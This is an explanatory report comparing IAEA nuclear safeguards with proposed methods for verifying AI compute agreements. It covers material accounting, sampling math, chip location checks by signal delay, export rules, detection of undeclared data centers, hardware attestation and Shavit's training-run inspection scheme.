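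Some materials are much closer to a weapon than others. A state with the right equipment could turn plutonium metal into weapon parts in 7 to 10 days, while low-enriched uranium would take 3 to 12 months. The agency sets a timeliness goal for each type of material, which is the time within which it aims to detect a diversion:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Timeliness goal |
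|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, unused or separated from spent fuel | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in other forms | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in other forms | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

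The quantities and conversion times come from the current IAEA glossary, and the timeliness goals come from its 2001 edition. The agency still uses at least the strictest of these goals. A report by the IAEA (2025) describes a July 2025 letter reminding Iran of the one-month goal because a check of its highly enriched uranium was overdue. For metal, even a monthly check could come too late, because conversion takes only about a third of a month.

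Inspectors plan their samples for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the material and the site. A single check with a 20% chance of detection deters only a state that would lose more than four times as much if caught as it would gain if not. Repeated checks raise that chance, because missing material usually stays missing. Twelve independent monthly checks at 20% would have a 93% chance (1 − 0.8¹²) of detecting the loss, but by then the state might have had most of a year to use the material.

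Critics have long disputed the quantities. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading them as the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore notes that its chronic lack of money makes any change politically charged. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats the group's call to cut the quantities about eightfold, which would bring plutonium down to 1 kg. If that figure is right, a state could take enough plutonium for several bombs and still stay below the IAEA's threshold. The IAEA has not changed its uranium figures since 1980.

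### Balancing the books

Nuclear material accounting resembles the way a warehouse checks its stock. The operator divides a plant into zones, called material balance areas, and measures everything that enters or leaves each one. It takes a full physical inventory at the beginning and end of each period, and the state reports the results to the IAEA. The two inventories and the recorded flows should then agree:

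MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

Here PB is the inventory at the beginning, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the inventory at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". If a plant starts with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and ends with 204 kg, its MUF is 6 kg.

At a store of sealed fuel assemblies, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, because staff can count whole objects. A plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel handles liquids and powders, which staff can't measure perfectly. The IAEA expects an error of about 1% in the balance of such a plant, or roughly 8 kg for one that handles 800 kg, so a MUF of 6 kg could easily be measurement error. If the agency accepts a 1% risk of a false alarm, it can treat only a MUF above about 19 kg as suspicious. A state that removed a significant quantity, which is 8 kg of plutonium, would have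 about a 9% chance of setting off that alarm.

More frequent balances make a sudden theft easier to detect. With monthly balances, the same plant would handle about 67 kg per period with an error of about 0.7 kg, so a loss of 8 kg in one month would be obvious. A state that took 0.7 kg a month would still be hard to catch from any single balance, so the agency also follows the running total.

The operator keeps the accounts. Inspectors compare them with the state's reports, calculate how much material should be present, and measure a random sample of it. These checks guard against two kinds of cheating. An operator who removes material without changing the accounts leaves a gap in the balance. If the operator also falsifies the accounts, they can still balance, and inspectors will find the loss only by measuring the containers.

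Seals and cameras protect the results of measurements between visits. Some seals have unique markings that inspectors can check, while others record every opening electronically and protect the data with cryptography. If a seal is intact, inspectors can usually skip a second measurement. A broken seal may have an innocent explanation, so inspectors measure the material again to find out.

Unpredictable inspections are harder to prepare for. The agency normally gives at least 24 hours' notice at sites with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere, but it can make some visits unannounced. At fuel factories under short-notice random inspection, operators send data on their work to an electronic mailbox in near real time, so they have already declared what they hold when an inspector arrives. Inspectors can also visit several plants at once, so that a state cannot move material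 between them and have it counted twice.

Some checks must also protect industrial secrets. At certain enrichment plants, inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, but agreed procedures limit what they can learn about the machines.

### How many items to check

Suppose a site has N items, d of them are missing, and inspectors check n at random. Each missing item has a chance of about 1 − n/N of escaping the sample. All d escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. If inspectors accept a probability β of missing the breach, they set this expression equal to β and solve for n:

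n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

For an inventory of 10,000 AI chips with 100 missing and β = 0.05, the result is 295.1. The IAEA rounds up, which gives 296 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 10 are missing, inspectors need 2,589 checks, or more than a quarter of the inventory. The agency's three standard levels need fewer:

| Detection probability | 100 chips missing | 10 chips missing | 1 chip missing |
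|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23 | 221 | 2,000 |
| 50% | 70 | 670 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 228 | 2,057 | 9,000 |
| 95% | 296 | 2,589 | 9,500 |

The formula slightly overestimates the number of checks needed. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, by Krieger and Burr, explains that it approximates an exact formula. The exact formula gives 294 and 2,588 checks for the two chip examples at 95%. The size of the inventory has little effect if the missing share stays the same. A million chips with 10,000 missing would need 300 checks, but with only 100 missing they would need about 29,500. Designers therefore need to decide how many missing chips matter before they can estimate the cost of inspection.

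Inspectors divide the significant quantity of a nuclear material by the average amount in each item to get d, the number of items a state would have to empty to obtain that quantity. For plutonium, the significant quantity is 8 kg, so if each container holds 2 kg, d is four. A state could also take a little from each of many containers, so inspectors combine quick tests for empty items with precise measurements of a smaller number.

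The calculation also assumes that an inspector who checks the right item will recognize the problem. If a fake chip passes inspection half the time, 296 checks have only about a 77% chance of detecting the loss of 100 chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) addresses this problem for data centers by proposing that inspectors match chips to unique identifiers as well as count them.

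### What the accounts missed in Iraq

Sampling and balancing both begin with a list the state supplies. Iraq had been a party to the NPT since 1969, and inspectors visited its Tuwaitha nuclear research center twice a year. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1992), the facilities they inspected took up little more than a quarter of the site. They had routine access to agreed points at declared facilities and little information about anything else.

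After the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers in Iraq. They uncovered a large secret weapons program, part of which was near the sites under safeguards, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995). The declared highly enriched fuel for Iraq's two research reactors appeared to be intact. The accounts for that fuel had been accurate while Iraq pursued a different route to a bomb.

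Iraq at first declared only the material the IAEA already knew about. According to the Federation of American Scientists, soldiers kept inspectors out of military camps that held uranium enrichment equipment. The inspectors photographed a convoy leaving through a back entrance, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots.

More thorough checks of the declared fuel would have done almost nothing to expose this program. The IAEA had good evidence about declared material but very little for Baker and colleagues' claim 2B, that no large undeclared sites existed. The agency already had a legal right to request special inspections beyond the routine ones, but it needed a reason to suspect a location and had to consult the state first.

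### The Additional Protocol

In 1993 the IAEA began a program to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, which states can accept on top of their existing safeguards. Joining is voluntary, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. States that join must report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines, some waste and related research, and let inspectors into more places.

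The protocol also lets the IAEA take environmental samples at places it chooses. Inspectors wipe surfaces with clean cotton cloths, and laboratories examine particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across. A particle's composition can show whether someone has enriched uranium or separated plutonium, even if the material is gone. Sampling across a whole region requires separate approval from the agency's board.

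With this wider access, the agency can sometimes conclude that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful use, as it first did in 1999. It can then reduce some routine inspections, because low-enriched uranium is less dangerous in a country with no hidden plant to enrich it further. Confidence that there are no hidden data centers would likewise justify lighter checks at declared ones, though clean records at declared sites would not justify a lighter search for hidden ones.

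The agency now analyses the routes by which each state could obtain a significant quantity of nuclear material. One route might begin with spent fuel from a declared reactor, continue with secret processing at a declared plant, and end at a hidden workshop. Planners then set detection targets for the steps along each route.

Even so, evidence of hidden work may come late and leave some questions unanswered. In a statement to its board, the IAEA concluded that three undeclared locations in Iran had been part of a nuclear program that ran until the early 2000s. Some of the work had used undeclared material, and the agency could not determine whether that material was still outside safeguards.

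### Which tools carry over to AI

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines 24 of the IAEA's tools one by one, whereas many proposals for an "IAEA for AI" concern the institution as a whole. For each tool, she looks for an equivalent for model development and for compute, and considers how hard it would be technically, institutionally and politically, and how soon it could start. Many of the nuclear tools depend on measuring nuclear material. The ones that don't are easier to transfer to AI, and she discusses three of them in detail.

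She rates an open-source database as highly feasible. The IAEA's system collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts review the results. Independent researchers could build a similar database of AI model releases, patents and chip shipments. They would need money but no permission from governments or developers.

Voluntary reporting receives a medium rating. Some states give the IAEA trade data beyond what their agreements require, or report more often. AI developers already publish "system cards" describing their models' abilities and risks, and could add incidents, audits and detailed test results. Companies might disclose more to prevent stricter laws, but they could stop whenever disclosure became inconvenient.

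Krawec rates inventory reports for data centers as having low feasibility. At nuclear sites, such reports list the type, amount, form and location of all material. A data center's report would list its chips, servers, networking equipment and cooling systems, and the company would send it confidentially to an international authority. The list would be simple to write, but no such authority exists and nobody could compel companies to submit a report.

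These ratings describe how easy each tool would be to introduce, and the easier tools would mostly contribute less to proof. An open-source database may reveal a suspicious building, but developers choose much of what appears in public. The inventory report is also only a declaration, but inspectors can test its specific claims, and the sampling formula cannot work without it. Krawec recommends comparing open sources, voluntary disclosures and outside checks, as the IAEA compares several sources of information about each state.

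Physical inspection needs no new technology either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes checking whether the list of chips is complete by comparing declared clusters with manufacturers' and distributors' sales records. These records would provide a source for the list other than the party being checked, which was part of what was missing in Iraq.

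### Chips compared with fissile material

Chips and fissile material are both physical and hard to produce. Chips are easier to account for in one respect, because they are separate objects. A chip inventory should therefore balance exactly, as it should for a store of fuel assemblies, and any missing chip needs to be explained.

Plutonium used in a bomb is missing from the store, but a chip used for a secret training run is still in its rack when the inspector returns. Seals on the building and a perfect count of the chips would not reveal the run. A verifier therefore has to account for the work as well as the chips, which resembles balancing the material in a plant full of liquids. If 10,000 chips run for 30 days, a 1% gap in the records leaves 72,000 of 7.2 million chip-hours unaccounted for. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for each chip, that is about 10²³ operations in a month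 and 1.2 × 10²⁴ in a year, above the lowest of the limits that Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

Environmental sampling, which can detect uranium particles that have been on a wall for years, has no close equivalent for AI because a finished training run leaves no such residue. Power use and heat can reveal a data center while it operates, but they do little to identify past work.

The NPT also treats states unequally. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China, choose which facilities to offer for safeguards, and the IAEA selects among them. Other states can withdraw material from safeguards for permitted military uses such as submarine reactors. Most of the largest AI developers are in the United States and China, so a similar exemption in an AI regime would exclude many of the most important sites from verification.

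### A significant quantity of compute

A limit on training can be converted into a number of chips. Suppose a rule forbids unapproved runs of 10²⁵ operations and each chip again performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 90 days one chip completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations, so a violator would need about 3,200 chips. Over a year, about 800 would be enough. A significant quantity of compute therefore has to specify a period of time as well as a number of chips, whereas 8 kg of plutonium is the same amount whether someone takes it in a day or over a year.

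An AI inspectorate could deal with faster chips by counting each chip according to its performance, much as the IAEA counts the uranium-235 in a container and not just the total weight of uranium. Better algorithms are harder to deal with, because inspectors can't see them by examining the hardware.

If training efficiency doubled every year, then after three years a violator could train the same model in 90 days with 400 chips instead of 3,200. In an inventory of 100,000 chips, inspectors would then need 747 checks, rather than 94, to have a 95% chance of detecting that chips were missing. The violator could instead keep using 3,200 chips and finish in about 11 days. A monthly inspection that would have come two months before the end of the 90-day run would then probably come after the run had finished.

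The IAEA's definition covers any amount of material for which a weapon "cannot be excluded". A chip threshold set by the same standard would also need to allow for secret methods, because a leading laboratory may be ahead of the published research that a regulator can follow. If the laboratory's methods might be four times as efficient, the cautious threshold falls from 3,200 chips to 800. Many more ordinary data centers would then be subject to inspection, and their owners would have good reason to object.

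The right threshold also depends on the rule's purpose. If the aim is to stop anyone from secretly overtaking the leading developers, the threshold can follow the largest approved runs, which may keep growing. If the aim is to keep everyone below a fixed level of dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. Lowering it on an agreed schedule would avoid a new negotiation each year, but the schedule might be too fast or too slow. Alternatively, a technical body could revise the threshold. Moore's account of plutonium suggests that governments paying for the inspections would resist lowering it often.

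Under annual doubling, the number of chips required would fall from 3,200 to 50 after six years, few enough to fit in seven eight-chip servers. Counting chips can control a forbidden run while it requires thousands of them, but long before it needs only 50, inspectors would have to find sites that look like any small company's computer room.

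## Checking where AI chips and data centers are

A limit on where a chip may be located is about the narrowest rule an AI regime could verify. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers still get some in. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls this diversion indisputable, though its volume is unknown. A regulator can check whether a chip has left its approved country without knowing what the chip computes or for whom, so the check can be cheap and expose few secrets. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, checking location helps verify claim 2B, that no large undeclared clusters exist, but does almost nothing for the other three claims.

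### Distance from delay

GPS is the obvious way to locate something, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that its signals often can't get through the walls of a data center and that a smuggler could fake them. Delay is harder to fake. The check has three steps:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. This is a form of attestation, a signed statement by a chip about itself.
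3. The landmark checks the signature and records how long the reply took.

Nobody can prepare the reply in advance, because the number is different each time. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be:

d ≤ v × t / 2

Here d is the distance, v is the signal's speed and t is the round-trip time. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 km/s. If the reply arrives after 1 millisecond (ms), the signal can have covered at most 200 km there and back, so the chip is within 100 km. Radio signals travel at almost 300,000 km/s, so a verifier allowing for a radio link would use a limit of 150 km.

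The chip is usually closer than the limit set by the reply time, because cables take detours and the equipment at each end needs time to respond. An operator can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there to a landmark in Singapore would take at least 26 ms through fiber, and a reply after 1 ms rules out Shenzhen. A reply after 40 ms shows only that the chip is within 4,000 km, so it could be in Shenzhen or in a Singapore building with a poor connection. The method can therefore prove that a chip is where it should be but not that it is in China, so it works best when the rule requires the owner to show that the chip is in an approved place.

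Using several landmarks can narrow a chip's possible location to the area where their circles overlap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found the method much less precise than GPS but precise enough for export controls. Developers have demonstrated it on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026).

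### What the verifier still has to trust

The verifier has to trust that the secret key never leaves the chip. If someone extracts it, another device near the landmark could answer for a chip that is thousands of kilometres away. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies this as the main security problem and predicts that chips will need better protection against tampering. The level of protection needed depends on who might try to extract the key. A government laboratory might succeed where a smuggling ring can't, so a system that is good enough for export controls may be too weak for a treaty.

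The verifier also has to trust the landmark server's location and clock, and the honesty of its operator. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) instead describes a protocol that combines signed delay measurements from many servers and still gives a sound location when a large fraction of the participants cheat.

A signed reply identifies a chip but not the company responsible for it, so the verifier needs a register of which chip belongs where. Chips can change hands several times, and CSET wants a single body, such as the government, the chip designers or a trusted third party, to track each chip's intended location through every resale. If the register lists the wrong destination, an accurate measurement won't raise an alarm, and nobody will check a chip that the register leaves out. Unlike the distance limit, which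 rests on physics, the register relies on reports from sellers and owners, so this part of the system is an audit.

### Cost and value for enforcement

CSET compared the available methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they were. It preferred a central system of delay checks, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. Delay checks were more robust than video inspections, inventory software or asking owners to mail in chips for examination. They also cost less than physical inspections and scale better as the number of chips grows.

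CSET describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS had estimated that a software-only delay system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The estimates are for different systems, because CSET's preferred system also needs inspectors to investigate the results.

CSET judges that the method's main benefits are leads for investigators and higher costs for smugglers, but warns that its shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention. One difficulty is that smugglers can keep chips disconnected from the verifier's servers, and other chips stop responding for innocent reasons. Suppose a register lists a million chips, smugglers have taken and disconnected 1,000, and 1% of the rest fail to respond in a given month because of repairs or network faults. The regulator would see 10,990 unresponsive chips, only about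 one in eleven of them smuggled. Patterns help to separate them. If 500 chips sold to one new customer stop responding in the same week, that is a much better lead than 500 scattered failures.

### Tags, sales records and inspections

Other methods cover some of the gaps in delay checks, and each has its own weakness:

| Method | What it can show | What it relies on | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
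| Signal delay | A working chip is within a certain distance of a server | The chip's key, the servers and the register | Chips that are switched off, in storage or in transit |
| Tamper-evident tags | Nobody has opened or removed the tagged equipment | Tags that are hard to copy, and someone to examine them | The time between examinations |
| Sales records | Who bought each chip and who should have it now | Honest reports from sellers and buyers | Unreported resales and disguised buyers |
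| Spot inspections | The chip is in its rack on the day of the visit | Access, short notice and a way to recognise the real chip | High cost and the time between visits |

Tags do the same job as the seals on nuclear containers. A tag on a crate works in a warehouse, where a delay check is of little use because the chips aren't running. Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments* reports that US investigators have also hidden active trackers in selected shipments they suspected were bound for China. These trackers can help build a case against a particular smuggler, but they don't cover ordinary shipments.

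Sales records provide the list of chips that the other methods check against. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) proposed that companies notify the Commerce Department whenever they export controlled chips or transfer ownership of them. The records would be more reliable if the seller and the buyer reported separately, because both would then have to lie to falsify an entry.

Inspectors can limit their checks by sampling, while a server can query every connected chip each day. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using delay checks first, then sending inspectors or asking for video when something looks wrong. This makes good use of inspectors' time, provided they also visit some sites that raised no alarm. Otherwise they would never discover that someone had defeated the delay check.

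Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which systems regularly confirm that they are still together without revealing where they are. This would expose someone who removed a few servers, but it would miss a smuggler who moved the whole cluster together.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Congress is close to requiring some of these checks. Legislators introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to American Compass, a policy group. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed to add it to the annual defense bill along with two other measures on chip exports. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval the bills'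 supporters needed. The final text of the defense bill had not appeared by December 4.

The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the mechanism could be a location signal from the chip, an inspection of the facility or a statement from the company. The signal comes closest to verification, an inspection is an audit, and a statement requires trusting the company. The bill would let officials choose any of the three, so passing it would not by itself determine how strong the checks will be.

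Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill requires only "periodic" audits, not the short-notice visits that nuclear inspectors sometimes make. The Commerce Department could require such visits when it writes the detailed rules, since the bill doesn't forbid them.

Opponents say that tracking may not work or may make chips less secure. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, but they put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that compulsory location features would give attackers new openings. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act*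 that the bill's text does not allow officials to require a kill switch or any other mechanism that hinders a chip's operation. That answers the fear of remote shutdown, but a location service could still have security flaws, which would matter more if every exported chip had to use it.

Nvidia already sells chips with much of the technology these checks need. Data center owners use its free, optional Fleet Intelligence software to monitor their chips. Nvidia says that chips from its two latest generations can sign daily reports showing that nobody has tampered with their configuration. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported that the software would also estimate location from the time a chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia lists inventory, health alerts and integrity checks as the released version's main features, but not location. Nvidia would not say whether the technology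 could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). As long as the software is optional, smugglers can choose not to install it. It can help honest owners demonstrate compliance, and a compulsory system could probably build on it.

### Chips that foreign companies rent

Suppose a company in Malaysia legally buys 1,000 advanced chips and installs them in its own data center. Every day, each chip passes its location check by responding to a nearby landmark server within 1 ms. A Chinese company then rents all the chips over the internet and trains a model on them, which gives it the compute that the export controls were supposed to deny it.

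The US government addressed this problem with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wants to stop companies from getting around limits on shipments by using data centers in third countries. The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data center will provide significant compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there.

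Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, slightly fewer than the 800 chips that could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in a year. Data centers that share their work over a network count as one. Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license.

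To apply this rule, a regulator has to know who the customer is, who owns that customer and how much compute it uses. The rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. A data center that relies on this exemption has to know what the customer's workload does, and signal delay provides no evidence of that.

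Most of this evidence comes from contracts, ownership records and the data center's own usage logs. The rule therefore relies on audits and on the honesty of companies that earn money from the customers they are supposed to screen. These companies have a strong reason to comply, because losing access to US chips would cost many data centers far more than losing one customer. But the threat works only if officials can discover violations. A customer may use a subsidiary that conceals its owner, or rent from several unconnected providers, none of which can see how much computing power it rents in total.

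Location still matters under the new rule, which requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because the bureau considers the risk of diversion there high. US-based companies are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. Delay checks could help show that those chips stay in the approved country, but separate customer checks would be needed to establish who uses them.

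### Finding undeclared data centers

A delay check works only for registered chips, so a government has to look for other signs of a data center full of unregistered ones. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines several signs that a government can look for without the suspected country's permission.

Satellites are good at detecting construction. For example, independent analysts used commercial images to identify new tunnels at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. Commercial satellites can distinguish objects less than a metre across, so analysts may also see specialised cooling units or equipment deliveries. Infrared images can reveal the heat of a large computing site even when its purpose isn't visible. However, heat and cooling equipment show only that a building uses a lot of power, and many factories and ordinary data centers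 do too.

Power data gives a rough measure of scale. Suppose each AI chip needs 1.4 kW, including its share of the server and cooling. A site with 100,000 chips would draw 140 MW, which would be hard to overlook in a country's electricity data. The 3,200 chips that could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in 90 days would need only about 4.5 MW, and plenty of industrial buildings use that much. Estimating compute from power also requires a guess about the chips' efficiency. If they are twice as efficient as assumed, the site can do twice the estimated work. Wasil and colleagues caution that such coarse measurements may detect only large violations.

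Supply-chain records can show that a country has imported many more chips than its declared data centers need. Banks can flag large purchases of specialised hardware or payments that don't fit a buyer's stated business. These records may point to missing chips without showing where they went, and customs data is less useful in a country that makes its own chips. Employees, contractors and intercepted messages can reveal details that the other sources lack, such as the purpose of a building, but a government cannot count on having a source inside every secret project.

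Analysts have only moderate confidence in these methods. Wasil and colleagues think the methods, used together, could plausibly detect large AI infrastructure and unusual patterns in power use, imports and payments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expresses more doubt about finding secret data centers and recommends focusing on the chips and their supply chain.

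### Training spread over many sites

One reason for that doubt is distributed training, in which several data centers train the same model over a network. The 3,200 chips could occupy 32 sites with 100 chips each. Each site would draw about 140 kW, less than many large supermarkets, and its heat and electricity use would attract little attention.

Suppose analysts have a 50% chance of finding the single large site and an independent 0.5% chance of finding each of the 32 small ones. Their chance of finding at least one small site is 1 − 0.995³², or about 15%, so splitting up the chips reduces the risk of discovery by more than two thirds. If the chance for each small site were above about 2.1%, splitting would not help the violator, because the chance of finding at least one would be 50% or more. But a government that finds one small site has found only 1/32 of the operation, and may not recognise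 it as part of anything larger.

A violator who spreads chips across more sites usually has more staff, suppliers and network traffic to hide, so dispersal may weaken detection by satellites and power data more than detection by human intelligence. Dispersal also limits how much work a regime can save by ignoring small data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium site that could contribute to a large forbidden run, and concludes that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small sites.

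Splitting chips among many buildings does not make a gap in production and sales records harder to find. If 3,200 chips are missing from the register, the gap is the same size whether they are in one building or 32. But the register will be least complete for chips that companies sold before it existed.

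## Attesting training runs and safety tests

At the end of a location check, a chip signs a random number, which shows that the chip is on and nearby. A similar signature can cover the software the chip is running. A verifier who trusts that signature can establish remotely that a particular training program or safety test ran on a particular machine. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, this evidence mainly supports claim 1A, that operators describe their declared work accurately. It also supports claim 1B where a rule depends on test results.

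### How a chip reports its software

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the process, which starts in the factory and ends with a comparison by the verifier:

1. The manufacturer burns a unique secret number into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from it, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
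2. When the machine starts, each layer of software computes a fingerprint of the next layer before starting it. The chain runs from the firmware, which is the code closest to the hardware, through the operating system to the application.
3. The chip signs a report containing all the fingerprints and, as in a location check, a new random number from the verifier.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved ones. Changing a single character of the software would change its fingerprint, so the verifier sends data to the machine only if they all match.

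A fingerprint is just a number, so the verifier also needs to know which program produces it. Trask and colleagues recommend publishing the source code in a form that always compiles to the same file. Anyone can then rebuild the program and work out the expected fingerprint, and a single honest person who gets a different one can expose a substitution. The lowest layers of firmware are an exception because Intel and AMD keep that code secret, so users have to trust them.

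AI work needs a second report because most of the computation takes place on an AI chip attached to an ordinary processor. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how an Nvidia chip signs its own measurements and the random number, and how the verifier compares them with reference values. The two reports together may still not cover the model. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) notes that the weights also need a fingerprint, which not every deployment makes. Without a fingerprint, two different models loaded into the same approved program would produce the same reports.

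### Hiding data from the machine's owner

Confidential computing uses these chips to run a program in an enclave, an area that the machine's owner can't look into. The chip creates a new key each time an enclave starts and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The key never leaves the hardware, and the chip destroys it when the enclave stops. A cloud company can switch the machine off, but it will see only encrypted data if it examines the enclave's memory.

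Two parties who distrust each other can use an enclave to run a program on their private data. Both read the program in advance and check the signed report, then send in their encrypted data. The program releases only the answer they agreed on. For example, two millionaires could find out which of them is richer without disclosing their bank balances.

Encryption slows training and inference, though less than it used to. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the slowdown on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Well-configured inference lost about 1–3% of its speed. Training on all eight chips lost 10–13%, which would add at least nine days to a 90-day run. Most of the training slowdown came from encrypting the data that the chips constantly exchange, while the arithmetic itself was hardly affected.

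Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, tested speed but assumed the security was sound. They tested only one server, while a run on 3,200 chips would need 400. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI on a meeting of more than 100 specialists, describes current versions as generally impractical for training or running the largest models.

For smaller models, the most direct way to verify training is to do all of it inside an enclave. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that attests to training, fine-tuning and testing on Intel and Nvidia hardware. A language model's dataset is often too large for protected memory, and training programs read it in random order. The system therefore fingerprints each record as it enters the enclave and combines the fingerprints into a total that doesn't depend on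 their order. The verifier can check that total against a reference value without seeing the data. The overhead was below 11% for common operations. The design assumes that Intel's and Nvidia's hardware works as described and that nobody attacks it physically.

### Shavit's scheme for training runs

The best-known early proposal for verifying training made the opposite assumption. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, expected that a state with unlimited access to its own chips could defeat their protections. He therefore combined records kept by the chips with visits by inspectors:

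1. At random moments, firmware pauses the chip and copies the model weights in its memory. The chip stores a fingerprint of the copy, and the developer keeps the copy itself.
2. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register of owners. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored fingerprints.
3. For each fingerprint, the developer must present a training transcript, consisting of the training data in order, the settings, and the weights saved at regular intervals, known as checkpoints. At this stage the developer hands over only fingerprints of these files.
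4. The developer then loads the real files onto a trusted cluster, a set of computers that both sides have secured and cut off from the outside. Software there tests whether the declared run would have produced the recorded weights, and whether it obeyed the rule.

The copies are taken at random times because a developer who knew when the next one was due could put other weights in memory beforehand. Inspectors visit in person because most attacks on a chip's hardware cause damage that would be very hard to hide from them. A state that successfully altered thousands of chips could still be caught if one of them turned up in the inspectors' sample.

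An inspected chip exposes a forbidden run only if it took part and made at least one copy during the run. If a chip makes f copies a day on average, the chance that it made at least one in t days is 1 − e^(−ft). When a share q of all chips took part, the number of inspections needed for a detection probability p is:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q(1 − e^(−ft)))

Suppose 3,200 of a company's 100,000 chips spend 30 days on a run that has already passed the limit, and each chip makes a copy every ten days on average. Inspectors would need to examine 98 chips for a 95% chance of finding evidence, compared with 93 if every chip in the run had made a copy. If each chip made a copy every 100 days on average, they would need to examine 360. Less frequent copying interrupts the developer's work less but requires more inspections.

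Shavit also estimated how many inspections it would take to cover the whole world. With 10 million chips in existence, a 90% chance of catching any training run of about 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end would require roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector handled 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280 in 2021. The number grows with the stock of chips, so the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite would require about 470 inspectors.

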